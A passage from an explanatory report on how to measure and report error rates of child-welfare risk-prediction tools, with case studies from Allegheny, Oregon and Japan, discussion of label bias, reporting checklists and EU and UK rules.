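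The best-known critic is Virginia Eubanks, whose 2018 book *Automating Inequality* argues that the tool amounts to profiling the poor, because families who rely on public services have longer records and these are used to calculate the score. The county disputes this. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that such tools carry this risk, and their results show how hard it is to settle the matter with removal data. Among investigated children with the top score of 20 on the copied model, 50% of Black children and 30% of White children went into care.

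They read this as the model overestimating the risk for White children relative to Black children. That is correct if "risk" means the risk of removal. But the removal records would look the same if equally endangered children had the same score and officials were quicker to remove the Black children.

### Oregon's two models

Oregon based its Safety at Screening Tool on Allegheny's. In November 2019, Oregon DHS, the state's human services department, described the tool as giving each child two scores from 1 to 4. The first is for the chance of removal within two years if the state investigates, and the second is for the chance of a later investigation if it doesn't. The developers trained the first model only on past reports that screeners had sent for investigation, and the second only on those they hadn't.

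They tested the removal model on records of 144,166 children, 7% of whom the state later removed. They then set different thresholds for racial and ethnic groups to bring error rates closer together, which narrowed the range of false positive rates across groups from 15–34% to 20–27%.

| Removal model | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 33% | 29% |
| False positive rate | 17% | 21% |
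| Children scoring 3 or 4 | 21% | 24% |
| Accuracy | 81% | 79% |
| Youden's J | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Oregon DHS describes the fall in accuracy as a minimal loss of predictive performance. Judged by J, there appears to have been no loss, since accuracy fell only because the tool was flagging more children. A tool that flagged nobody would have been 93% accurate. After the adjustment, about one in five flagged children was later removed.

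Oregon also reported removals separately for children whose reports it had investigated and those whose reports it had screened out. A screened-out child could still enter care after a later report.

| Removal score | Share removed, investigated | Share removed, screened out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62% | 40% |
| 3 | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.4% |

Combining these figures with the number of children at each score gives a true positive rate of about 75%, a false positive rate of about 23% and precision of about 26% for investigated children. For screened-out children, the true positive rate is about 68%, the false positive rate about 18% and precision about 14%. Allegheny's published rates come only from investigated children, so they may differ from the rates for all callers by similar amounts.

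There are two likely reasons why children with the same score had such different outcomes. Screeners may have noticed dangers that the score missed, and investigated those children. Investigations may also have led to removals that would not otherwise have happened. Oregon's figures don't show how much each contributed.

Oregon stopped using the tool in 2022, in favour of a screening process that officials said would be more racially equitable.

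### Japan's trial of 100 cases

In March 2025 the *Yomiuri* newspaper reported that Japan's Children and Families Agency had shelved an AI tool for judging child abuse because it was wrong 60% of the time. The government had spent about a billion yen on it. *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment* (Kishimoto and Kudo, 2025) traced the story to a document the agency had published the previous December. The tool was meant to help child guidance centres decide whether to take a child into temporary custody. Staff filled in 91 items, and the tool gave scores from 0 to 100 for the need for custody and the risk of further abuse.

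The full results are in Nomura Research Institute's 2025 report on the use of digital technology in these centres, *児童相談所業務におけるデジタル技術の利活用の在り方に関する調査研究事業*. Ten local authorities supplied 100 past cases and ran them through the tool. Senior staff at each centre then said whether the scores matched their own impression of each case.

| Senior staff's view | Custody score | Further-abuse score |
|---|---|---|
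| About right | 37 | 49 |
| Too low | 41 | 36 |
| Too high | 13 | 7 |
| Range too wide to use | 8 | 3 |
| Could not say | 1 | 5 |

The "mistakes" in the headline were therefore cases in which senior staff had doubts about the custody score. The agency counted 62 of them, while Nomura counted 63, apparently including the one case on which staff could not give a view.

These figures can't be turned into false positive or false negative rates. The tool gave a score, often a range, and nobody set a threshold. The authorities had picked the cases to cover different kinds of abuse, home circumstances and custody decisions, so the mix did not match a real caseload. The staff also knew how their centre had handled each case, and saw the tool's score before they judged it.

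The trial still gave good reasons for caution. The expert panel had decided that no high-risk case should get a low score, and staff thought the custody score was too low in 41 cases. They explained that the form recorded whether a child had a bruise but not how bad it was, and had no item for a child who was frightened of a parent. The panel concluded that the agency should postpone the national launch. The agency now plans to use AI to transcribe and summarise interviews, and to base any future risk tool on written notes.

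Kishimoto and Kudo also examine an earlier Japanese case involving a different tool. A four-year-old girl died in Mie Prefecture in 2023, over a year after staff had decided to leave her at home. They made that decision the day before they received an AI's "protection rate" of 39%, although news reports suggested that the figure was the reason for it. The figure meant that staff had taken the child into custody in 39% of similar past cases. Even if it was accurate, it could have been a poor measure of the danger, because staff may have been wrong to leave the child at home in many of the other 61%.

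### When the recorded outcome is a decision

Allegheny's tool has the same limitation. A false positive there is a flagged child whom no judge removed from home within two years. That child may have been safe all along, may have been in danger that nobody could prove, or may have become safe because a grandmother moved in or a parent got treatment. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an investigation can be justified even if the child never goes into care.

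They suggest an "oracle test", a thought experiment in which we imagine a tool that predicts removal perfectly and ask which worries remain. Its error rates would be zero, but it would still predict what officials do and repeat any bias in their decisions.

A hypothetical example shows how much the record can distort the error rates. Among 1,000 families, 100 have a child who will be seriously harmed unless someone steps in. A tool flags 80 of these families and 180 of the other 900, so its actual sensitivity is 80% and its actual false positive rate is 20%. Researchers can't tell which families belong to which group, so they have to rely on one of three kinds of record.

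| What researchers compare the flags with | True positive rate | False positive rate | Youden's J | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real danger | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 31% |
| A court's removal decisions | 54% | 23% | 0.32 | 22% |
| The real danger, but only in investigated families | 88% | 27% | 0.61 | 40% |
| Harm that occurs after flagged families get help | 67% | 23% | 0.43 | 15% |

In the second row, the court removes children from 60 of the 100 dangerous homes and, mistakenly, from 45 of the 900 others. If its mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, the tool flags 48 of the 60 and 9 of the 45, or 57 of the 105 removals. It also flags 203 of the 895 families whose children stay at home. Researchers would call all 203 false positives, although 32 of those homes were dangerous.

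A court's mistakes can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. Suppose the court and the tool both react to a long history of referrals, and the tool has flagged all 105 families whose children the court removes. Measured against the court's decisions, the tool's true positive rate would be 100% and its false positive rate 17%, even though it still misses 20 of the 100 dangerous homes.

The third row shows the problem of selective labels, which arises when researchers can see the outcome only for cases that the agency handled in a certain way. Investigators always discover the truth in this example, but they visit only 478 families. These include 72 of the 80 dangerous homes that the tool flagged and 10 of the 20 it missed, along with 108 of the 180 safe homes it flagged and 288 of the 720 it did not. The measured true positive and false positive rates are both too high because screeners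 tended to investigate the same families that the tool flagged. The measured true positive rate can also be too low. If screeners heard about emergencies that were not in the records, and investigated all 20 dangerous homes that the tool missed but only 40 of the 80 it flagged, the measured rate would be 67%, compared with a true rate of 80%.

In the last row, every flagged family gets help, and it prevents the harm in half of the dangerous homes. Only 40 of the 80 correct warnings then come true, and the other 40 look like false alarms. If the help prevents a share h of the harm, the measured true positive rate is

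TPR × (1 − h) / (1 − h × TPR)

If an agency acted on every warning and its help always worked, none of the predicted outcomes would occur, and every warning would look like a false positive in the data.

When the outcome is removal, acting on a flag can have the opposite effect. A flag makes an investigation more likely, which may in turn make removal more likely, so some flags may turn out to be correct partly because they led to an investigation.

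Training data also reflect the effects of help. Mishler and colleagues simulate a school district that wants to predict which pupils will fail. In one group, 40% of pupils would fail without a tutor, and 60% of those pupils already have one. If tutoring prevents half of the failures that would otherwise occur, a model that flags 80% of recorded failures and 10% of recorded successes would flag only 59% of the pupils in this group who would fail without a tutor. Pupils who passed because they had a tutor are recorded as successes, so the model doesn't flag most pupils like them. If the district tutored only the pupils the model flagged, the share of pupils in this group who need a tutor and have one would fall from 60% to 59%.

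Balancing the classes solves none of these problems. In the court example, 40 children in danger are labelled "not removed", and dropping, copying or synthesising cases does not correct those labels. A balanced test set drawn at random from the court's two classes would still give error rates of about 54% and 23%. Converting these to the real base rate would give a precision of 22%, which is correct for removal, but the precision for danger is 31%. Balancing the training data would change how often the model predicts removal, but would not train it to predict danger.

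### Better ways to measure error

Researchers can instead try to predict what would happen under one specified decision, such as leaving the family alone. Mishler and colleagues define error rates in this way. Their counterfactual false positive rate is the share flagged among people who would have been fine without any intervention:

cFPR = P(flagged | no bad outcome if nobody intervenes)

The counterfactual false negative rate is the share not flagged among those who would have come to harm.

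Nobody can observe what would have happened to a helped family without the help, so researchers estimate it from similar families that got none. Suppose the help programme in the example has no room for 60 of the 260 flagged families, for reasons unrelated to their risk. Harm will occur in about 18 of the 60, or 31%, which is the tool's true precision. Applying that 31% to all 260 flagged families gives an estimate of 80 in which harm would occur without help. Harm also occurs in 20 unflagged families, so this method gives the correct true positive rate, 80 out of 100.

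The estimate depends on families who received no help being comparable to families with similar records who did. That is doubtful for a child abuse hotline. Screeners hear the allegation, which Allegheny's model doesn't use, and they are more likely to investigate when it sounds serious. The families they don't investigate may therefore be safer than their records suggest, in which case researchers would underestimate the risk to those they do.

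Studies of bail decisions can avoid this problem because courts may assign cases to judges more or less at random and the judges decide independently. Chouldechova and colleagues say this approach doesn't work in Allegheny, where screeners and supervisors work in the same place and influence each other. They did look at children whom the county screened out but investigated soon afterwards because of another call. In preliminary results the model still performed well on these children, but they are not typical of screened-out children, since someone was worried enough to call again.

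Specifying the decision also doesn't improve the outcome measure. Mishler and colleagues used re-referral in their Allegheny example, but the county abandoned a re-referral score because many repeat calls don't merit services.

Hospital records are one alternative to recorded decisions, because child welfare staff don't create them and they also cover screened-out children. When the developers of Allegheny's tool linked its scores to hospital data, they found 14.5 injury visits per 100 children with the top score, compared with 4.9 per 100 children scoring 1 to 10. This is good evidence that the score reflects more than the habits of caseworkers and judges.

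But the visits were for injuries of any cause, and many childhood injuries are accidents. Poor housing may cause some of them, and poverty may also raise the score. Neglect often leaves no injury. An injury visit is therefore too crude a measure to give a false positive rate for maltreatment. Any help the family got also affects this measure. Deaths from maltreatment are a clearer outcome, but there are too few to train a model on.

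An agency can also ask experts to read a sample of files and judge whether each child needed protection. They can recognise that a warning was justified even if the child was not removed, and they can take account of help the family received. The Japanese trial was a review of this kind. Its weaknesses suggest that the agency should draw the files at random from flagged and unflagged cases, hide the scores and the final decision, and have two people from outside the office judge each file separately. Even then, the reviewers would know only what caseworkers wrote down, and would sometimes disagree about what counts as danger.

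Such a review is much better at checking flags than at finding missed children. In the court example, 203 flagged families kept their children, and 32 of those homes were dangerous, so a random sample of 100 would contain about 16 correct warnings. Another 692 families were not flagged and kept their children, and only eight of those homes were dangerous. A random sample of 100 from this second group would contain about one dangerous home, and roughly three in ten such samples would contain none.

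## How to report the results to people who will act on them

Managers deciding whether to use a classifier mainly want to know how many families it will flag, how many of those flags will be wrong and how many children it will miss. Published studies often leave out the figures needed to work this out, although reporting nine items would be enough.

The table below gives the figures for the invented tool from earlier sections, which has a true positive rate (TPR) of 80%, a false positive rate (FPR) of 20% and a base rate of 5%. The researchers have 25,000 closed cases. They set aside 5,000 for testing and use the other 20,000 for training, first dropping negative cases at random from the training set until the classes are equal.

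| What to report | The invented tool | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| The positive outcome, in words | "Hospital or court records show serious harm to a child in the family within 12 months" | Readers who guess wrongly will swap the two error rates |
| Class counts before and after balancing, for training and test data | Training: 1,000 positive and 19,000 negative before, 1,000 of each after. Test: 250 positive and 4,750 negative, unchanged | "We balanced the data" doesn't say which data |
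| All four counts on a natural test set | 200 true positives, 50 false negatives, 950 false positives, 3,800 true negatives | Readers can check every other figure |
| Both error rates, with 95% intervals | False negative rate 20% (16% to 25%), false positive rate 20% (19% to 21%) | One rate alone can look perfect for a useless tool |
| Precision at the real base rate | 17% (15% to 20%) | Staff need to know how often a flag is right |
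| Scores of one-outcome predictors | Flag nobody: 95% accurate, finds none of the 250. Flag everyone: 5% accurate, finds all 250 | The tool's 80% accuracy means little without them |
| The threshold, who chose it and why | A risk of 5%, which the director chose after consulting caseworkers and parents | The threshold sets the balance between the two errors |
| Calibration | Average predicted risk 5.3%, actual rate 5.0%, after correcting for the balancing | Readers need to know whether a "10% risk" means 10% |
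| Rates by group, with group sizes | See the next table | Overall rates can hide a group the tool serves badly |

An agency that can afford only a balanced test set should say so, and explain how it selected the cases and where its base rate comes from. It should also recalculate precision at that base rate.

The calibration entry should also include the slope, because the average prediction can be right even if individual predictions are poor. Andersen and colleagues explain that the ideal slope is 1, and that a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. Non-statisticians may prefer a chart with cases sorted into ten groups by predicted risk, showing how many in each group had the outcome. Intharah and colleagues advise against resampling if a probability will inform a decision. Researchers who still resample should recalibrate on data with the original class mix.

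The group figures might look like this, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Families tested | 4,150 | 850 |
| Families with the outcome | 200 | 50 |
| True positive rate | 81% (75% to 86%) | 76% (63% to 86%) |
| False positive rate | 19% (18% to 20%) | 25% (22% to 28%) |
| Precision | 18% | 16% |

Safe families in group B are clearly more likely to get a false alarm. The tool may also miss more of the children in danger in group B, but 50 positive families are too few to tell. Without the group sizes, readers might take both gaps equally seriously.

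Publishing the training data as well is dangerous if the researchers used SMOTE, because attackers could recover the real records of the rare class, which in child welfare could be those of children who were harmed. Each synthetic record lies on a straight line between two real ones, so when three records are in line, the middle one is usually synthetic. Intharah and colleagues describe an attack by Ganev and others that uses this to separate the real records of the rare class from the synthetic ones without error. A second attack uses only synthetic records and recovers 85% of the real ones on average.

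### The same results, stated well and badly

Most readers find counts of families easier to use than rates. A clear statement for the invented tool could read:

> Of every 1,000 families reported to us, about 50 have a child who will be seriously harmed within a year. The tool flags 230 families. A child will be harmed in 40 of them, and the other 190 are false alarms. A child will also be harmed in 10 of the 770 families the tool does not flag. About one flag in six is correct, and a family without a flag is not necessarily safe. If we picked 230 families at random, we would find 11 or 12 of the 50. We tested the tool on 5,000 closed cases that we had not used to build it, in which harm was as common as in our real caseload. Allowing for chance, the tool may find between 37 and 42 of the 50 families. We counted only harm that appears in hospital or court records. The director chose the threshold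 after consulting caseworkers and parents. Among families where no child is harmed, the tool flags 25% in group B and 19% in group A.

Here is a misleading version:

> In tests on 500 families, our AI tool was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guesswork. It identified 80% of the families where a child was in danger, and 80% of its warnings were correct.

Every figure in the second version could be true if the researchers kept the 250 positive test families, chose 250 of the 4,750 negative ones at random, and got the expected 50 false positives. But the statement omits that half the families in this test had a harmed child, compared with one in 20 of the families the agency deals with. Someone who disliked the tool could mislead people just as easily by saying only that 83% of its warnings are wrong, which is also true but leaves out that the tool finds three and a half times as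 many families with a harmed child as random selection would.

A caseworker who sees a flag mostly needs the second paragraph of the clear statement. A court needs a further warning, because the one-in-six figure describes all flagged families when someone reports them. By the time a case reaches court, an investigation has usually revealed much more about the family, so the figure no longer applies. The judge may also have seen the records that produced the flag, in which case counting the flag as extra evidence would count those records twice.

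It also helps to compare a new tool with whatever staff use now. *Machine Learning for Social Services* (2017) did this for an Illinois program that gives extra support to pregnant women at high risk of a bad birth outcome. The researchers used records of 6,457 women and chose between models by precision, which makes sense when a program has limited places. The models did up to 36% better than the state's paper questionnaire. The researchers also gave an estimate that managers can use, which was that better selection would let 100 to 170 more high-risk women get the service each year. An improved paper questionnaire did up to 22% better than the old one, so an agency could get much of the benefit without a computer model.

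### How many cases the test needs

The number of cases needed to estimate an error rate depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a 95% margin of error of d, the usual approximation is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected rate and n is the number of cases of the relevant class. For a true positive rate near 80% and a margin of 5 points, n is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 positive cases. The size of the whole test set then depends on the base rate.

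| Margin on a rate near 80% | Positive cases needed | Natural test set, 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 62 | 1,240 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 4,920 |
| ±3 points | 683 | about 13,700 |

A random sample of 4,920 files will contain fewer than 246 positives about half the time. Drawing about 5,500 files would make a shortfall unlikely. A researcher who can't estimate the rate in advance should assume 50%, the worst case, which requires 385 positives for a margin of error of 5 percentage points.

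If the records are already electronic and the outcomes known, the agency can simply run the tool on all the closed cases it did not use for training. Sampling by class saves money when someone has to enter information by hand for every test case, as staff did in the Japanese trial. In that situation, the agency could take 246 positives and choose the number of negatives according to how precisely it wants to know the precision. An approximate 95% interval for the odds that a flag is right comes from multiplying and dividing the estimated odds by

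exp(1.96 × √((1 − TPR)/(n₊ × TPR) + (1 − FPR)/(n₋ × FPR)))

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative test cases. With 246 of each, the invented tool's precision could be anywhere from 14% to 21%. With 1,000 negatives the range is 15% to 19%, and a further 1,000 would narrow it only slightly. The agency would therefore need about 1,250 files instead of 4,920, provided that it knows the base rate and draws both classes at random.

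These calculations treat the cases as independent, but siblings usually have similar predictions and outcomes. The standard correction multiplies the number of cases needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of children per family and ρ is the correlation between siblings' results. With two children per family and a correlation of 0.8, the agency would need 443 positive cases instead of 246. Counting families instead of children avoids the problem.

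Comparisons between groups need even more cases. Estimating the true positive rate to within 5 points takes about 246 positives in each group, and estimating the gap between two groups that precisely takes about 492 in each. Many agencies will never have that many. An agency with 50 positive cases a year would need five years of records to reach 246, and its procedures may have changed over that time. It may be better to use the most recent year's cases, accept a margin of about 11 points, and update the report annually.

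### Weighing a separated family against a child in danger

The harm from a false positive depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag led straight to removal, the invented tool would wrongly separate 190 families in every 1,000 while protecting children in 40. If a flag led to a visit instead, and staff then wrongly removed children from 2% of the safe families they visited, about four families would be wrongly separated and another 186 would be visited needlessly. A report that gives only the false positive rate leaves out this difference.

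One way to compare policies is by expected cost. Let C_FN be the harm from missing a family where a child is in danger and C_FP the harm from a false alarm. The expected cost per case is

π × (1 − TPR) × C_FN + (1 − π) × FPR × C_FP

where π is the base rate. Only the ratio of the two costs affects which policy is best, so we can set C_FP at 1 and write k for C_FN. The table gives the cost per 1,000 families for three values of k.

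| Policy | Dangerous homes missed | False alarms | Cost if k = 3 | Cost if k = 19 | Cost if k = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 50 | 0 | 150 | 950 | 4,950 |
| Use the tool | 10 | 190 | 220 | 380 | 1,180 |
| Flag everyone | 0 | 950 | 950 | 950 | 950 |

The tool is the best of the three policies if k is between 4.75 and 76. The lower limit is the number of false alarms per correct flag (190/40), and the upper limit is the number of safe families per dangerous one among those the tool doesn't flag (760/10). The people choosing the policy therefore don't have to agree on an exact value for k. If one thinks missing a child is 10 times as bad as a false alarm and another thinks it is 50 times as bad, both should prefer the tool to the other two policies.

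The table assumes that a visit always protects the child. If visits work only half the time, the lower limit rises from 4.75 to 9.5. The harm counted for a false alarm should also include the risk of a wrongful removal. If removal is 100 times as bad as a needless visit and follows 2% of false alarms, a false alarm is on average three times as bad as a needless visit (1 + 0.02 × 100). Assuming visits always work, the tool would then be better than flagging nobody only if missing a child were at least 14.25 times as bad as a needless visit.

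Net benefit, which appeared earlier in the study of ovarian tumours, expresses the same comparison in correct flags:

net benefit = π × TPR − (1 − π) × FPR × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the risk at which acting and not acting seem equally good, so k = (1 − t)/t. If t is 5%, k is 19, and the tool's net benefit is 0.04 − 0.19 × 0.05/0.95, or 0.03. It is as useful as a tool that correctly flags 30 families per 1,000 without any false alarms. Flagging nobody always has a net benefit of zero, and so does flagging everyone when t equals the base rate. If t is 20%, the tool's net benefit is slightly negative, and the agency would do better without it. If researchers have the scores, they should recalculate both error rates with the threshold set to each value of t, since a different t would usually require a different threshold.

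### Can such harms have a price?

An agency that can't visit everyone has to set a threshold, and any threshold implies a trade-off between a number of home visits and a child's death or the loss of a parent, even though many people will object that these can't be traded. A threshold of 5% implies a k of 19, and a threshold of 1% implies a k of 99.

This reply has limits. The implied trade-off is meaningful only if the scores are calibrated, and it may reflect the number of staff rather than anyone's judgement about harm. Most importantly, the argument applies much better to visits than to removals. An agency has to choose whom to visit first, but a court should separate a family only if the evidence about that family justifies it, however many other children a looser rule might protect.

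The choice of threshold is probably easier to discuss without assigning a value to each kind of error. Suppose a stricter threshold would give the tool a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 10%. In every 1,000 families, it would find 35 of the 50 dangerous homes and raise 95 false alarms. The current threshold finds five more dangerous homes but raises 95 more false alarms, or 19 for each extra home. A director can ask caseworkers and parents whether that trade-off is worthwhile, and record the answer in the report.

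Russell would include leaders, front-line workers and affected communities in such discussions, and warns them to look out for a bias toward intervening too often. Officials may be tempted to do so because needless interventions harm people one at a time, while a single disaster can shake a whole community. Russell also found that validation reports for risk assessments in the justice system typically concentrate on AUC. Two of the reports, from Minnesota and New York, didn't examine false positives or false negatives.

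### What the reporting standards require

The most relevant reporting standards come from medicine, and agencies can use most of their contents unchanged. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of prediction models. Under item 13, researchers who corrected class imbalance should state why and how, and whether they then recalibrated the model or its predictions. The item doesn't distinguish between training and test data, so researchers who balanced both could comply by saying so, even if they reported no results on test data with the natural class proportions. According to the glossary, test data should represent the population in which people will use the model, but this is part of a definition, not a checklist item.

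*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a 34-question tool for judging how well researchers built and tested a model. If they used methods to correct class imbalance, one question is whether they tested the model on data without that correction, and another is whether they recalibrated it. A "no" answer doesn't automatically mean a high risk of bias, so an assessor could still accept a balanced test set of real cases if the researchers had converted the results properly.

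There is still a small gap when researchers train on the natural mix and balance only the test set to save money. An assessor might decide that they used no method to address class imbalance and skip the question. The assessor should catch the problem through more general questions about study design and whether the participants were representative, but those don't mention class balance.

The 15-item checklist by Intharah and colleagues is for studies that propose or compare versions of SMOTE, so agencies will need only parts of it. The most useful items are reporting the class counts, comparing the model with one trained without resampling, and fitting every step on the training data alone. Following the last item would normally leave the test set in its natural proportions, although this isn't stated in the checklist.

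This table compares the three standards with the nine items from the start of this section, plus the natural test set.

| Item | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI | SMOTE checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Class counts in the data used | Yes | No | Yes |
| Natural test set | Glossary only | Yes, if researchers used imbalance methods | Implied |
| All four counts | No | No | No |
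| Intervals for the results | Yes | No | Standard deviations |
| Precision at the real base rate | No | No | No |
| One-outcome predictors | No | No | No |
| Threshold | How researchers chose it | No | Its value |
| Calibration | As an example of a measure | As an example of a measure | If the study uses probabilities |
| Rates by group | Yes | Guidance on fairness, no separate question | No |

A study could therefore satisfy all three without reporting how often a flag would be right in practice, or whether the model is more accurate than flagging nobody. An agency that commissions a model should require both in the contract.

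### Legal duties in the EU and the UK

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes some of this compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires the instructions for use to state a system's level of accuracy and the measures of accuracy used. Article 13 requires them to also report performance for specific groups of people, where appropriate. The high-risk list in Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. That probably covers a tool that decides which families qualify for help, but it less clearly covers one that ranks hotline calls by danger.

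These duties don't apply yet. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date for the systems in Annex III. The original date was August 2026, but an amending law postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). By October, only one standard had appeared, and it covers quality management, so providers still have no official EU standard for measuring accuracy.

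The Act doesn't define accuracy or mention balanced test data. A provider could declare the invented tool to be 80% accurate without adding that flagging nobody would be 95% accurate. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms a system's expected performance. Article 10 also requires the data to be sufficiently representative. A precision of 80% from a balanced test would be hard to defend as expected performance when the real precision is 17%, but no provision explicitly rules it out.

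The amendments to the EU's AI Act should make it easier to report error rates by group. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extends this permission, with the same safeguards, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. An agency that buys a tool could therefore check the error rates for each ethnic group itself, where this is strictly necessary.

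UK public bodies use a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard to publish information about their algorithmic tools. An agency could put its counts per 1,000 families in the field for the model's performance, but it largely chooses which measures to report. In 2024 the government made the standard compulsory for central government, but not for the councils that run children's services in England.
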